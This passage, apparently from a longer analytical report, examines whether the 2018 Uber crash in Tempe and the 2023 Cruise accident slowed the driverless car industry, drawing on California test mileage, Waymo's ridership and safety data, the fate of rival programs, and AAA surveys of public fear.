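| 2019 | 2.88 million | +40% | 64 |
| 2020 | 1.99 million | −31% | 55 |
| 2021 | 4.1 million | +106% | 50 |
| 2022 | 5.7 million | +39% | No figure |
| 2023 (Cruise accident) | 9,068,861 | +58% | 38 |
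| 2024 | 4,498,066 | −50% | 31 |
| 2025 | Over 9 million | Doubled | No figure |

The number of permits overstates the size of the industry, because many permit holders do not test. Only 28 of the 62 permit holders tested in 2018, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Robot Cars On Average Required A Human Takeover Every 14 Miles Driven*.

### After the Tempe crash

Test mileage in California roughly quadrupled in the reporting year that included Herzberg's death. About 70% of that year came after the crash, so companies across the state probably did not stop testing for long.

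However, most of the increase came from two companies. Waymo drove 1,271,587 miles in 2018 and Cruise drove 447,621, according to The Robot Report. Together they drove 84% of the state's total. Even if these two had driven every test mile in California in 2017, they would still account for about 79% of the increase. All other companies together drove only about 330,000 miles in 2018. The fourfold rise therefore shows that two well-funded companies kept expanding, but it is weak evidence about whether the crash discouraged smaller ones.

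The rise also looks larger because 2017 was a slow year. Waymo alone reported 635,868 miles in 2016, according to Consumer Watchdog, more than the whole industry drove in California in 2017. Waymo's 2018 mileage was almost exactly double its 2016 mileage, which is healthy growth over two years but much less than the comparison with 2017 suggests.

The 2019 figures are better evidence, because that whole reporting year came after the crash. Mileage rose another 40%, with Cruise driving 86% more than in 2018 and Waymo 14% more. Some smaller programs grew even faster. Pony.ai went from about 16,000 miles to 175,000, and the Chinese search company Baidu from 18,000 to 108,000. The DMV also approved 427 new safety drivers in 2019, Insurance Journal reported, so companies were still recruiting for the job even though the safety driver in Tempe had failed to prevent the crash.

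A few companies tested less in California in 2019. Apple's mileage fell by about 90%, and Aurora's and Nissan's each fell by more than half. The Uber crash may have made them more cautious, but they may equally have moved their tests to other states or private tracks. Together they drove about 95,000 fewer miles than in 2018, a drop smaller than Pony.ai's increase.

Uber's departure barely affects these figures because Uber did most of its testing elsewhere. It reported only 26,899 miles in California for 2018, about 1.3% of the total. California's records also exclude other companies' tests in Arizona, where the crash might have had the strongest effect. Waymo's program, the largest there, seems to have survived. In February 2020 Waymo said that most of its large-scale driving took place in Phoenix, where it was already serving thousands of riders.

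A pause of a few weeks could easily go unnoticed in yearly totals. If every company in California had stopped testing for a month after the crash, the state would have lost about 170,000 test miles, roughly a twelfth of the year's total, in a year when mileage rose by 1.5 million.

A stoppage of several months would be easier to see in the mileage, as the pandemic showed. Total mileage fell from 2.89 million in 2019 to 1.99 million in 2020, according to *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* (Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban, 2025). Cruise had to stop testing during stay-at-home orders and wildfires, the Detroit News reported, and Waymo's California mileage fell by more than half. No comparable drop appears after the Tempe crash, although rapid growth could have hidden part of one.

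The DMV's more detailed records give monthly mileage for each vehicle (Juliussen, 2024, *California DMV Disengagement Report 2023*). *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) describes a cleaned set of these records covering Waymo, Cruise, Pony.ai and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, from December 2017 to November 2019. Comparing March and April 2018 with the months around them would be a much better test for a short pause, at least at those four companies.

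### The halving after the Cruise accident

The Cruise accident also happened in a record year. When the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, 38 days of the reporting year remained. At its average rate up to then, Cruise would have driven about 300,000 more miles by the end of November, or about 3% of the state's total. Even without those miles, the total still rose by 3.3 million. In monthly data through November 2024, the busiest month on record was August 2023, with 1.05 million miles (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*).

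In the next reporting year, test mileage fell by 4,570,795 miles, or 50%, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). Driverless testing fell by 2,714,897 miles and testing with a safety driver by 1,855,898. These totals alone do not establish that the accident halved driverless car activity in California.

The 2023 company figures below come from The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024). The 2024 figures for Waymo and Zoox come from Cities of the Future's *Waymo and Zoox Lead the Way in AV Testing*, which rounds them. The row for other companies is the DMV's totals minus the figures for the named companies.

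| Test miles, millions | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 2.65 | 0 | −2.65 |
| Waymo | 4.86 | About 2.9 | About −2.0 |
| Zoox | 0.72 | Almost 1.0 | About +0.3 |
| All others | 0.84 | About 0.6 | About −0.2 |
| Total | 9.07 | 4.50 | −4.57 |

Cruise's absence accounts for 58% of the fall. Most of the miles it lost, 2,064,728, were driverless tests, which California had suspended. The other 583,624 must have been driven with a safety driver. The Robot Report calls them driverless, but the DMV's driverless total is too small to include them. Cruise could legally have continued testing with safety drivers, but it never resumed those tests in California. The state's order therefore directly explains about 45% of the fall, and Cruise's decision to stay away explains another 13%.

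Waymo's decline in test mileage accounts for most of the rest, about 43%, but its cars were driving more than ever. Waymo had moved much of its driving from testing to its commercial service, which operates under a deployment permit and so does not appear in the test reports. IIHS, a road safety institute funded by American insurers, cites company figures that Waymo's cars drove 13.5 million miles without a human driver in San Francisco in 2024 and another 5 million in Los Angeles. That total is more than four times the combined test mileage of all companies in California. Waymo's cars had driven only 70,000 miles without a driver in San Francisco in 2022.

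The change of permit accounts for only part of Waymo's decline. The whole industry drove only 552,895 driverless test miles in 2024, so Waymo's driverless testing must have fallen by at least 636,000 miles from 1,188,928 in 2023. The rest of its decline, between 0.8 and 1.3 million miles, was in tests with a safety driver. Waymo probably needed fewer of these tests in cities where its cars could already drive alone, and it may have sent some test cars to new cities.

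Other companies' mileage hardly changed overall. Zoox drove about 40% more test miles in 2024, even though it was developing robotaxis in San Francisco under the same regulators who had just suspended Cruise. The remaining companies drove roughly 240,000 fewer miles combined. They may have become more cautious after the accident, but there were other reasons to test less. The Chinese ride-hailing company Didi withdrew from California's program and several other Chinese companies scaled back their tests there while American lawmakers were scrutinizing them, according to *Chinese tech startups quietly stop testing driverless cars on Californian roads* (Carter, 2024).

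Companies had also been giving up their permits for years. The number allowed to test with a safety driver fell from 64 in February 2020 to 38 in February 2024, an average of six or seven a year, and by another seven in the following year. The number of new permits also fell, from four in 2022 to two in 2023 and one in 2024, according to Kowatek's *Autonomous vehicle testing in California dropped 50%. Here’s why*. The industry was consolidating before the Cruise accident, and the number of permits did not obviously fall faster afterward.

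Even Cruise's 58% share is a poor estimate of the accident's effect. If Cruise had kept its permits, it would probably have moved many of its miles from testing to commercial service, as Waymo did. California's test mileage might then have fallen sharply in 2024 even without the accident, while the public got more rides.

The test reports also understate how much driverless mileage Cruise lost. Cruise reported more than five million driverless miles before the accident, but at most 2.7 million of them could have been included in California's driverless test totals for 2022 and 2023. Cruise probably drove most of the rest under its deployment permit or in other states. That driving stopped too, but the test figures don't reflect it.

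Waymo's growth in California more than made up for the loss of Cruise's miles. Waymo drove 18.5 million driverless miles there in 2024, over three times as many as Cruise had driven anywhere in its history. The 2023 accident may still have reduced the state's total, since Cruise would otherwise have added its own miles.

Test mileage recovered to more than nine million in 2025, without Cruise. The other companies had driven about 6.4 million miles in 2023, so their testing was at least 40% higher than in the year of the accident. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* lists 3.3 million miles for Waymo, 1.2 million for Zoox and 160,000 for Nuro, about half the total. The group may have left out driverless tests, or other companies may have expanded a great deal.

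### Whether more miles meant better cars

Mileage measures how much companies tested, but it is a poor guide to how much they learned. A company can add miles by driving on easy roads or, like Uber in Tempe, by repeating a familiar route.

A fall in road testing need not mean slower progress, because a company can also improve its software without driving more, as Uber did while its cars were parked. Waymo made this argument in 2020, when it was defending itself against unflattering comparisons. It said that much of its development took place over billions of simulated miles, and that its California driving was mostly engineering work on a new system. It expected its California figures to vary with the timing of software releases and the places it tested, and considered comparisons between years invalid for that reason.

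A car that needs less help is usually a better car, so disengagement counts identify some very weak programs. Uber reported 70,165 disengagements in its 26,899 California miles, or 2.6 per mile. But each company decides for itself what to count, so a low count is not good evidence that a program is safe. Cruise reported none in 2023, the year the DMV declared its cars unsafe.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Nuro averaged 2,044 miles between disengagements in 2024 but only 646 in 2025, according to Consumer Watchdog, a persistent critic of the industry. Nuro's technology may have gotten worse, or the company may have moved to harder roads or told its safety drivers to take over sooner. A DMV spokesman told Insurance Journal in 2020 that a high number could reflect where and how a company tested. For the same reason, these reports can't show whether either accident slowed the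 technology's progress.

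## Rivals that expanded and rivals that closed

A pause of a few weeks may not show up in yearly mileage totals, but companies often announce one, as several of Uber's rivals did after Herzberg's death. The later history of those rivals gives a rough idea of how Uber and Cruise might have fared without their accidents. Many companies that never had a notorious accident still closed, shrank or sold their programs.

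### The pauses of March 2018

At least four other companies stopped testing on public roads within ten days of the Tempe crash.

| Company | Where | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | Japan, California and Michigan | To let its safety drivers recover emotionally | No end date announced |
| Nvidia | All its test locations | To learn more about the crash | No end date announced |
| nuTonomy | Boston | The city asked | Eight days |
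| Optimus Ride | Boston | The city asked | "A couple of days" planned |

Toyota suspended its self-driving car tests so that its drivers could "emotionally process" the death, according to AFP's *Toyota suspends self-driving car tests after Uber death* (2018), but it kept testing partly automated cars on closed tracks. The suspension had little to do with Toyota's technology. The company invested $500 million in Uber that August, so it cannot have lost much faith in self-driving cars, or even in Uber.

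Nvidia makes the chips that Uber's cars used, so it had reason to check whether its own product was involved in the crash. *Nvidia Suspends Self-Driving Car Tests in Response to Uber Crash* (Edelstein, 2018) reported that the company wanted to know more about the crash before it resumed testing.

NuTonomy's pause is the only one whose length is clear. On March 19, the day after the crash, Boston asked two startups, nuTonomy and Optimus Ride, to stop testing while it reviewed their safety procedures. The mayor, Marty Walsh, expected this to take "a couple of days," according to WBUR's *Boston's Walsh Puts Self-Driving Vehicle Tests On Hold After Arizona Fatality*. Insurance Journal's *NuTonomy Temporarily Halts Self-Driving Tests After Boston Asks* reports that nuTonomy confirmed it had complied. The company resumed testing on March 27 after talks with the city, according to Ayre's *NuTonomy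 Restarts Self-Driving Vehicle Testing In Boston Following Pause*. Boston cannot have learned much about the causes of the crash in eight days, since the NTSB took 20 months to establish them. The pause also did little to disrupt the companies' work. Optimus Ride was testing only in an industrial park by the harbor.

Most of the large programs carried on after the Uber crash. Ford confirmed that it would keep testing, and GM confirmed that it still planned to launch a car without a steering wheel in 2019, according to Quartz's *Despite Uber's fatality, most carmakers are carrying on with self-driving tests* (2018). BMW expressed sympathy but said the crash would not affect its project. A Hyundai executive promised to move more cautiously but did not announce a halt. In the week after the crash, Waymo, which was already giving rides to the public around Phoenix, announced that it would add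 up to 20,000 Jaguars to its fleet and open a commercial service there before the end of the year.

The companies that paused therefore mostly had small self-driving programs, whatever their size in other businesses. Waymo and Cruise, which drove 84% of California's test miles that year, announced no pause.

### No pauses after the Cruise accident

Nothing similar seems to have followed the Cruise accident. Waymo, the company with the most to lose, kept carrying paying passengers in the same city. Visual Capitalist's *Visualizing Waymo's Rise In Ridership* lists 38,473 paid Waymo trips in California in September 2023, 56,499 in October, 56,905 in November and 72,595 in December. The DMV suspended Cruise on October 24, so if Waymo had stopped for even a week afterward, November's figure would probably have fallen noticeably.

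Waymo's trips rose by almost half in October but were flat in November. Waymo may have held back while regulators were angry with Cruise. It may equally have run short of cars or had fewer riders over Thanksgiving, and one month of data is too little to tell.

Companies probably paused in 2018 and not in 2023 because the industry was at a different stage. A company that paused in 2018 lost a few weeks of tests, while Waymo would have lost fares and stranded its customers in 2023. Rivals also knew more in 2023 about what had gone wrong. When the DMV suspended Cruise, it publicly blamed the dragging and the company's failure to disclose it. Waymo could reasonably think that neither problem applied to it, whereas in the week after the Tempe crash nobody outside Uber knew why the car had failed to brake.

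### Waymo's growth

Waymo opened its paid service in the suburbs of Phoenix in December 2018, as it had promised nine months earlier. But it kept safety drivers in the cars and limited the service to a small group of customers. In California it started with free rides, also with safety drivers, and carried more than 6,200 people in the first month, according to *Waymo's robotaxi pilot surpassed 6,200 riders in its first month in California* (2019). Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and expanded it to San Francisco in 2022.

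Waymo passed one million miles without a human driver only in January 2023, almost five years after the Tempe crash, according to Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023). It then accumulated miles much faster, reaching 7.1 million by the time it released safety data that December and 22.2 million by June 2024, according to The Verge Today.

The table shows how Waymo's service grew across the United States. The May 2023 figure comes from eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. The two 2024 figures come from Silicon UK's *Waymo Doubles Weekly Paid Robotaxi Trips Since May* and Mathews's *Alphabet's robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone after doubling ridership* (2024). The April 2025 figure comes from James's *'We Can't Possibly Do It All Ourselves'* (2025), and the last two come from Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) and Stumpf's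 *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026).

| Date | Rides a week | Metropolitan areas |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 | 2 |
| May 2024 | About 50,000 | 3 |
| August 2024 | Over 100,000 | 3 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 4 |
| February 2026 | Over 400,000 | 6 |
| Autumn 2026 | Over 500,000 | 13 to 15 |

The number of areas in autumn 2026 depends on how one divides cities and suburbs. Herger (2026) counts 13 in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, Compton (2026) counts 14 in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, and Stumpf counts 15.

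Waymo's rides increased about fivefold in the year that included the Cruise accident, and about fivefold again in the following eleven months. If the accident slowed Waymo, its rides would otherwise have grown even faster.

The fleet also grew, from about 700 cars in August 2024 to roughly 4,000 in October 2026. Herger lists Bloomberg's estimates by city, with more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. By those estimates, more than half the cars are in California, the state that suspended Cruise.

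California has the best records for finding any effect of the Cruise accident, because companies must file quarterly reports there that list their trips by month. Abdelhalim's MIT study, *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*, counted 13.8 million Waymo trips in the state between August 2023 and December 2025. Trips grew by an average of 15% a month. Growth was fastest in mid-2024, when Waymo expanded into Los Angeles and ended its waiting list in San Francisco. Paid trips rose 56% from April to May 2024, more than six months after the accident.

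Abdelhalim found that only about 54% of Waymo's miles in California had a passenger aboard, so trips measure service to the public better than miles do. Passenger travel in driverless taxis still shows the same rise. According to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*, it stayed under half a million miles a month until mid-2024 and reached nearly five million by September 2025.

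Waymo's growth has become less steady in 2026. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the company gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, a record and 50% more than a year before. But in July and August it gave only about 288,000 a week, 9% fewer than in June. Hubbard notes that the drop coincided with the company's own pause in freeway driving. If the pause caused the drop, two months without freeways reduced Waymo's ridership more visibly than the Cruise accident did.

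In December 2025, Waymo was aiming for a million rides a week by the end of 2026 (Waymo, 2025). It will almost certainly miss that target, since in November 2026 it was still giving little more than half that many. It reportedly plans to have 8,000 cars by the end of December 2026 and 20,000 a year later. Reaching 8,000 would require doubling its October fleet in about ten weeks.

### Waymo's safety record

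Waymo might have avoided Cruise's fate because its cars were safer, or because it was lucky. Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 271.3 million driverless miles, through June 2026. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used public crash reports that outsiders can check.

Waymo counts every injury crash that it has to report to NHTSA, whoever was at fault. For human drivers, it divides the number of police-reported crashes in the same cities by the distance people drove, leaving out freeways. It then adjusts this rate for the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, because some neighborhoods are more dangerous than others. Finally, it raises the human rate to account for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police.

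Waymo found 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers. Over the whole distance, its cars had about 180 injury crashes, and human drivers would have had about 1,020. Waymo also found that its cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death.

Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer. The choice of city affects the comparison more. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the rate in Phoenix, so its cars look especially good in San Francisco. Even against the Phoenix rate, Waymo's San Francisco cars would have about two-thirds fewer injury crashes. The human benchmark covers only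 ordinary streets, so the comparison is not evidence that the cars are safe on freeways, where they have had trouble with construction zones.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, reached a similar conclusion. Researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not really crashes, then judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, since companies have to report many scrapes that people don't. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. However, they had only 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Judging what a driver would have reported involves some guesswork, but it would take many wrong guesses to erase a difference of 81%.

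Neither study shows whether Waymo's cars were safer than Cruise's. IIHS identified 50 Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, but Cruise did not publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

The San Francisco accident alone is weak evidence that Cruise's cars were unusually dangerous. By Waymo's estimate, human drivers would have had about two crashes that seriously injured or killed somebody over the roughly five million driverless miles Cruise covered in the city. Cars as good as Waymo's would have had about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such crash. The accident is therefore some evidence that Cruise's cars were worse than Waymo's, but a company with cars as good as Waymo's could also have had a serious crash, and would then have needed to handle the aftermath better than Cruise did.

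### Zoox, Tesla and the Chinese companies

Other companies have expanded since 2023, though none has come close to Waymo in the United States. Amazon's Zoox opened a service in Las Vegas in 2025 with a boxy vehicle that has no steering wheel. By spring 2026 it had expanded to Austin and Miami and quadrupled the area it covered in San Francisco, according to Noqta, a technology news site. GM had shelved a similar vehicle, the Origin, partly because it feared trouble with regulators, but Zoox's progress suggests that a patient owner could have dealt with that problem.

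Tesla began its autonomous rides in 2025 and still operates on a much smaller scale than Waymo, Stumpf writes.

Chinese companies such as Baidu and Pony.ai have built their largest services in China, where American suspensions do not apply. Pony.ai is also expanding in Europe, where it agreed with Uber and the Croatian company Verne to launch a robotaxi service in Zagreb. Its growth since California suspended its driverless testing permit in 2021 shows that a company can survive a suspension, at least when nobody is hurt and it has another country to work in.

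Waymo has been the only company with permission to charge for robotaxi rides in California since 2024, according to Our World in Data's *Total monthly distance traveled by passengers in California's driverless taxis* (2025). Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* argues that Waymo's advantage grows with every month that rivals wait for permits. San Franciscans could choose between two paid driverless services for less than eleven weeks in 2023, and have not had that choice since. The Cruise accident may therefore have harmed passengers in ways that trip totals don't measure, such as higher fares or fewer neighborhoods with service.

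### Programs that closed without an accident

Most companies developing driverless cars in 2018 have done much worse than Waymo. The table lists some prominent ones that closed, shrank or changed hands without a notorious accident of their own.

| Program | Date | What happened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive.ai, a Californian startup | June 2019 | Closed, and Apple took on some of its engineers | None in public |
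| Starsky Robotics, a truck developer | Early 2020 | Closed | AI improved too slowly, and investors lost interest |
| Lyft's self-driving unit | April 2021 | Sold to Toyota | To cut costs |
| Argo AI, owned mainly by Ford and Volkswagen | October 2022 | Closed | Ford expected no profit for years |
| Motional, owned by Hyundai and the parts maker Aptiv | May 2024 | Cut about 40% of its staff and postponed its driverless service | To develop the technology before expanding commercially |

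Amazon bought Zoox in June 2020 for about half its valuation two years earlier, according to DW's *Autonomous cars sector struggles to stay on course* (2020). The sale probably saved Zoox from closing, since Amazon could pay for years of further work.

Lyft is the best comparison for Uber. Both companies made their money from rides with human drivers, lost much of that income in the pandemic, and were paying for self-driving research that was not close to yielding a product. Lyft's self-driving program had no fatal crash, yet Lyft sold it less than five months after Uber announced its own sale. Lyft may have found it easier to sell once its main competitor had, but its sale is still good evidence that Uber would have been tempted to sell in 2020 or 2021 even without the Tempe crash.

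Argo and Motional were more like Cruise, because carmakers funded them. Ford gave up on Argo a year before the Cruise accident, so the accident cannot have influenced that decision. Motional grew partly out of nuTonomy, the startup that Boston had asked to pause in 2018. Aptiv stopped funding Motional within months of the Cruise accident, and Motional's owners may have been discouraged by what was happening to GM.

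Testing permits give a rough idea of how often programs end. In January 2019, 62 companies had permits to test with a safety driver in California, and by late 2026 only 26 did. At least 36 of the original 62 must have given up their permits in just under eight years, or roughly one in ten each year. At that rate, about a quarter of companies would leave in the 33 months between the Tempe crash and Uber's sale of ATG, and about one in eight would leave in the 14 months between the Cruise accident and GM's decision to close the business.

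These odds are crude because many permit holders never tested at all, and a company can leave California without closing. Uber and Cruise would also be expected to last longer than most permit holders because they were much larger and richer. But the figures suggest that Uber's exit needs less explanation than Cruise's. Uber was far behind and short of money, and it was common for such a company to leave within three years. Cruise closed in little more than a year even though it was among the leaders.

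All of these exits happened after the Tempe crash, which may have contributed to some of them by making investors more nervous. If so, fewer companies would have left without the accidents, and the comparison understates the harm the accidents did. The table doesn't list Tempe as a reason for any exit, though companies don't always give their real reasons.

### Missed deadlines

Companies were missing their own deadlines long before the Cruise accident, even when they had caused no serious accident. Two days after the Tempe crash, GM was still promising a car without a steering wheel for 2019. Cruise did not charge for a driverless ride until June 2022, and its cars still had steering wheels. Ford planned a commercial service for 2021, postponed it to 2022, and closed Argo that year without launching it.

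Both companies confirmed their targets after Herzberg's death, so they evidently did not expect it to delay them. They may have misjudged its effect, but they more likely misjudged the technology. Ford had set its target under its previous chief executive, so the target had nothing to do with the crash.

Even Waymo met its 2018 launch date only by keeping safety drivers in the cars. It planned for up to 20,000 Jaguars, but more than eight years later it has about 4,000 cars of all kinds.

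Better-run programs that had no such crash also missed their target dates, often by years, so Uber's failure to launch a service by December 2018 is poor evidence of how much the crash harmed its program.

### Investment

DW reported in 2020 that investment in self-driving technology began to slow after the Tempe crash, but it gave no yearly figures. Its examples are from 2020, when the pandemic was making it hard to raise money for almost anything involving travel. The best-documented deal between the crash and the pandemic, the $1 billion investment in ATG, is evidence against an earlier slowdown.

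Investors had lost confidence in several companies by 2020. Zoox lost about as much of its value as ATG did, even though it had no fatal accident, which is a reason to doubt that the Tempe accident explains much of ATG's fall.

Total investment in the technology had reached at least $100 billion by June 2026, according to Ars Technica's *Autonomous vehicles were supposed to cut traffic* (2026). Money was therefore not scarce in the long run, although much of it went to very few companies, and we can't tell from a single total whether either accident caused a dip. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 in a deal that valued it at $126 billion. Analysts had valued it at about $30 billion five years before, Fortune (2026) reported. Waymo borrowed another $5 billion in September.

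The Cruise accident evidently did not turn investors against robotaxis in general. Investors may even have found Waymo more attractive once its main American competitor was gone. But Waymo's success doesn't show how investors treated startups with no service yet, which might have had a much harder time raising money after GM wrote off a $10 billion investment.

### Why Waymo is an imperfect comparison

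Waymo's growth since 2023 is an unreliable estimate of how Cruise would have grown without the accident. Both companies were charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in August 2023, and by late 2024 Waymo was providing more than 100,000 rides a week and Cruise none. But the companies differed in several other ways, and most of these differences make the accident look more damaging to Cruise than it was.

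Waymo may have grown faster because Cruise's disappearance left it as the only company offering driverless rides in San Francisco. If many of Cruise's riders switched, the gap between the two companies overstates Cruise's loss. The early effect was probably small. Waymo's trips barely rose in November 2023, the first full month without Cruise, and the company kept a waiting list in San Francisco until June 2024, so extra demand from Cruise's riders would mostly have lengthened the list. The benefit may be greater now. Hubbard calculates that Waymo's cars drove almost 48% of their California miles without a passenger in the third quarter of 2026, up from 41% the quarter before. Waymo now seems to have cars to spare, and a competitor would take some of its riders.

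Cruise also lost thousands of employees, and some of its engineers presumably went to Waymo. That would exaggerate Cruise's loss in the same way. These engineers would also have kept using their experience there, so the accident may have delayed the technology as a whole less than it delayed Cruise.

After the Cruise accident, California's regulators had one fewer company to supervise, which may have helped Waymo get quicker decisions. If so, the comparison between the two companies overstates the accident's harm to Cruise. But the regulators had also just learned that a company might not tell them everything, and they may have examined Waymo more closely as a result. If this slowed Waymo down, the comparison understates the harm. Any extra scrutiny did not stop Waymo from expanding into Los Angeles within a year of the accident.

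The largest problem with the comparison is probably the difference between the two parent companies. Alphabet was worth nearly $4.2 trillion in February 2026 and can afford to lose billions on Waymo for years. In the summer of 2024, it committed $5 billion to Waymo over several years, while GM gave Cruise $850 million. GM might have given more if the accident hadn't happened, but it had much less to give. Cruise would therefore probably have grown more slowly than Waymo even without the accident, so the comparison again overstates the accident's effect.

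Waymo had also started earlier than Cruise, as a Google project in 2009. Contrary Research puts Waymo's trips at fewer than one million in 2023 and four million in 2024. If Cruise had tried to grow that fast, it might have had another accident.

Caution at Waymo would bias the comparison in the opposite direction. If Waymo grew more slowly because it feared becoming the next Cruise, the gap between the two companies understates Cruise's loss, and Waymo's growth is a poor guide to how fast driverless services could have spread without the accident. Waymo showed little sign of such caution in 2023 beyond one month without growth. It showed more after the 2018 crash. It opened its service with safety drivers that December, and a year after receiving California's first driverless testing permit, it had still not used it. The Tempe crash may have frightened the company, or its cars may not have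 been ready, and only Waymo's internal records could show which.

Comparing Cruise only with Waymo, the most successful survivor, also exaggerates how well Cruise would have done without its accident. Waymo stands out as a comparison because it succeeded. An observer in 2018 might have chosen Ford or Lyft instead, and concluded by 2022 that a company could avoid a notorious accident and still get nothing for its investment.

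Argo and Motional had owners more like Cruise's, and neither built a large driverless business. But comparing Cruise with them understates its prospects, because Cruise had got further than either by October 2023. It was already selling driverless rides in a major city and planned to expand to a dozen more. Without the accident, Cruise would probably have done better than those two and worse than Waymo, but that is a very wide range.

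## Public opinion, experiments on blame and share prices

Waymo's ridership kept growing after the Cruise accident, even though most Americans say they would be afraid or uncomfortable in a driverless car. Fear could still have delayed the industry by keeping some riders away, or by making politicians more cautious or investors less willing to fund years of development.

### Fear before and after each accident

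The American Automobile Association (AAA), a federation of motoring clubs, has surveyed Americans about self-driving cars since 2016. It ran one survey three months before the Tempe crash and an extra one a few weeks afterward.

The table shows the share of drivers who said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. The percentages up to April 2018 come from Korosec's *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (2018), and the first two sample sizes come from AAA (2017) and Fortune (2018). The later figures come from AAA's *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) and *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020), CBT News' *AAA survey reveals most drivers are fearful of autonomous vehicles*, AAA Oregon/Idaho's *AAA Survey finds Drivers remain Anxious about Autonomous Vehicles*, and F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear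 Driverless Tech* (2025).

| Survey | Afraid to ride | Sample | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 78% | 1,012 | Phone |
| December 2017 | 63% | 1,004 | Phone |
| April 2018 (after Tempe) | 73% | Over 1,000 | Phone |
| January 2019 | 71% | 1,008 | Phone |
| January 2020 | About 60% | 1,301 | Mostly online |
| 2022 | 55% | No figure | Mostly online |
| Early 2023 | 68% | No figure | Mostly online |
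| January 2024 (after Cruise) | 66% | 1,010 | Mostly online |
| January 2025 | 61% | 888 | Mostly online |

The 2020 figure is the 60% left after subtracting the 12% who would trust the car and the 28% who were unsure. The 2025 sample size comes from Kelley Blue Book. F&I and Showroom reports a sample of more than 1,000, perhaps because AAA interviews more people than it counts. In 2024, AAA interviewed 1,220 people, of whom 1,010 qualified.

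The share of respondents afraid of driverless cars rose by ten percentage points after the Tempe crash. Each survey has a margin of error of three or four points, so the margin on the change is five or six. The rise was almost certainly real, but it may have been only half as large as measured. Some of it may be due to a fatal crash that same month involving a Tesla on Autopilot.

The rise was largest among Millennials, from 49% to 64%, according to AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018). This is surprising because Millennials had been the keenest on the technology. However, they were only a small part of the sample of 1,000, so their figure is much less precise than the one for all drivers.

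Fear was still at 71% ten months after the crash, so the rise did not quickly fade. But the 63% recorded in December 2017 may not have been the normal level. In January 2017, before any self-driving car had killed a pedestrian, 78% of drivers were afraid. If the December sample happened to be less afraid than usual, part of the later rise was only a return to normal. AAA described the 2019 result in two ways. It wrote in its press release that attitudes had "not rebounded" since the crashes, but wrote in its fact sheet that feelings had stayed mostly unchanged over the years, with nearly three in four Americans afraid. Asked in AAA (2019) why fear had changed so little, its director of automotive engineering replied that it was "hard to say."

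Before Herzberg's death, a slight majority of Americans were at least somewhat worried about self-driving cars, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans had concerns about self-driving cars before fatal Arizona accident* (2018).

AAA's surveys can't show whether the effect of the Tempe crash lasted beyond January 2019, because AAA changed its method the next year and warned that the new results were not directly comparable with the old. It replaced phone calls with a mostly online panel and described the cars a little differently, asking in 2019 about "fully self-driving" vehicles and in 2020 about trusting a vehicle to drive itself with the respondent inside. The change had a large effect on the answers. Between April 2018 and January 2020, the share of drivers who were afraid fell, but the share who would trust the car also fell, from 20% to 12%, and the share who were unsure rose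 from 7% to 28%. People probably find it easier to tick "unsure" on a screen than to say it to an interviewer.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Public Understanding and Perception of Automated Vehicles, United States, 2018–2020* (2022), which draws on a separate yearly survey, found only marginal changes in attitudes over those three years. This suggests that opinion did not recover much after 2018. However, the foundation first asked these questions in 2018 and usually runs its survey in July or August, so it has no measure from before the Uber crash.

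The Cruise accident had no visible effect on AAA's results. Fear was two points lower in January 2024 than in early 2023, a change within the margin of error. The previous survey had recorded a 13-point jump, to what Carscoops describes as the highest level under AAA's current method. That jump was larger than the one after the Tempe crash, and it came at least six months before the Cruise accident. Since opinion can evidently move this much without such a notorious accident, the Tempe crash may not explain all of the ten-point rise in 2018.

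The market research company J.D. Power found much the same. It asks about 3,000 vehicle owners how comfortable they would be with fully automated vehicles and combines their answers into an index from 0 to 100. The index had fallen from 42 in 2021 to 37 in July 2023 (*Stakes are High and Consumer Confidence is Fragile for Automated Vehicles*, 2023). In August 2024, ten months after the accident, it was 39 (*Mobility Confidence Index Study in Collaboration with the MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology*, 2024). There is no sign of a fall after the accident, but the small rise may not be real either, because the company used six measures of comfort in 2023 and seven in 2024.

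Perhaps the Cruise accident scared people for a few weeks and they had calmed down by January. It may also have mattered less because the woman survived, or because two-thirds of drivers were already afraid and most of the rest were unsure.

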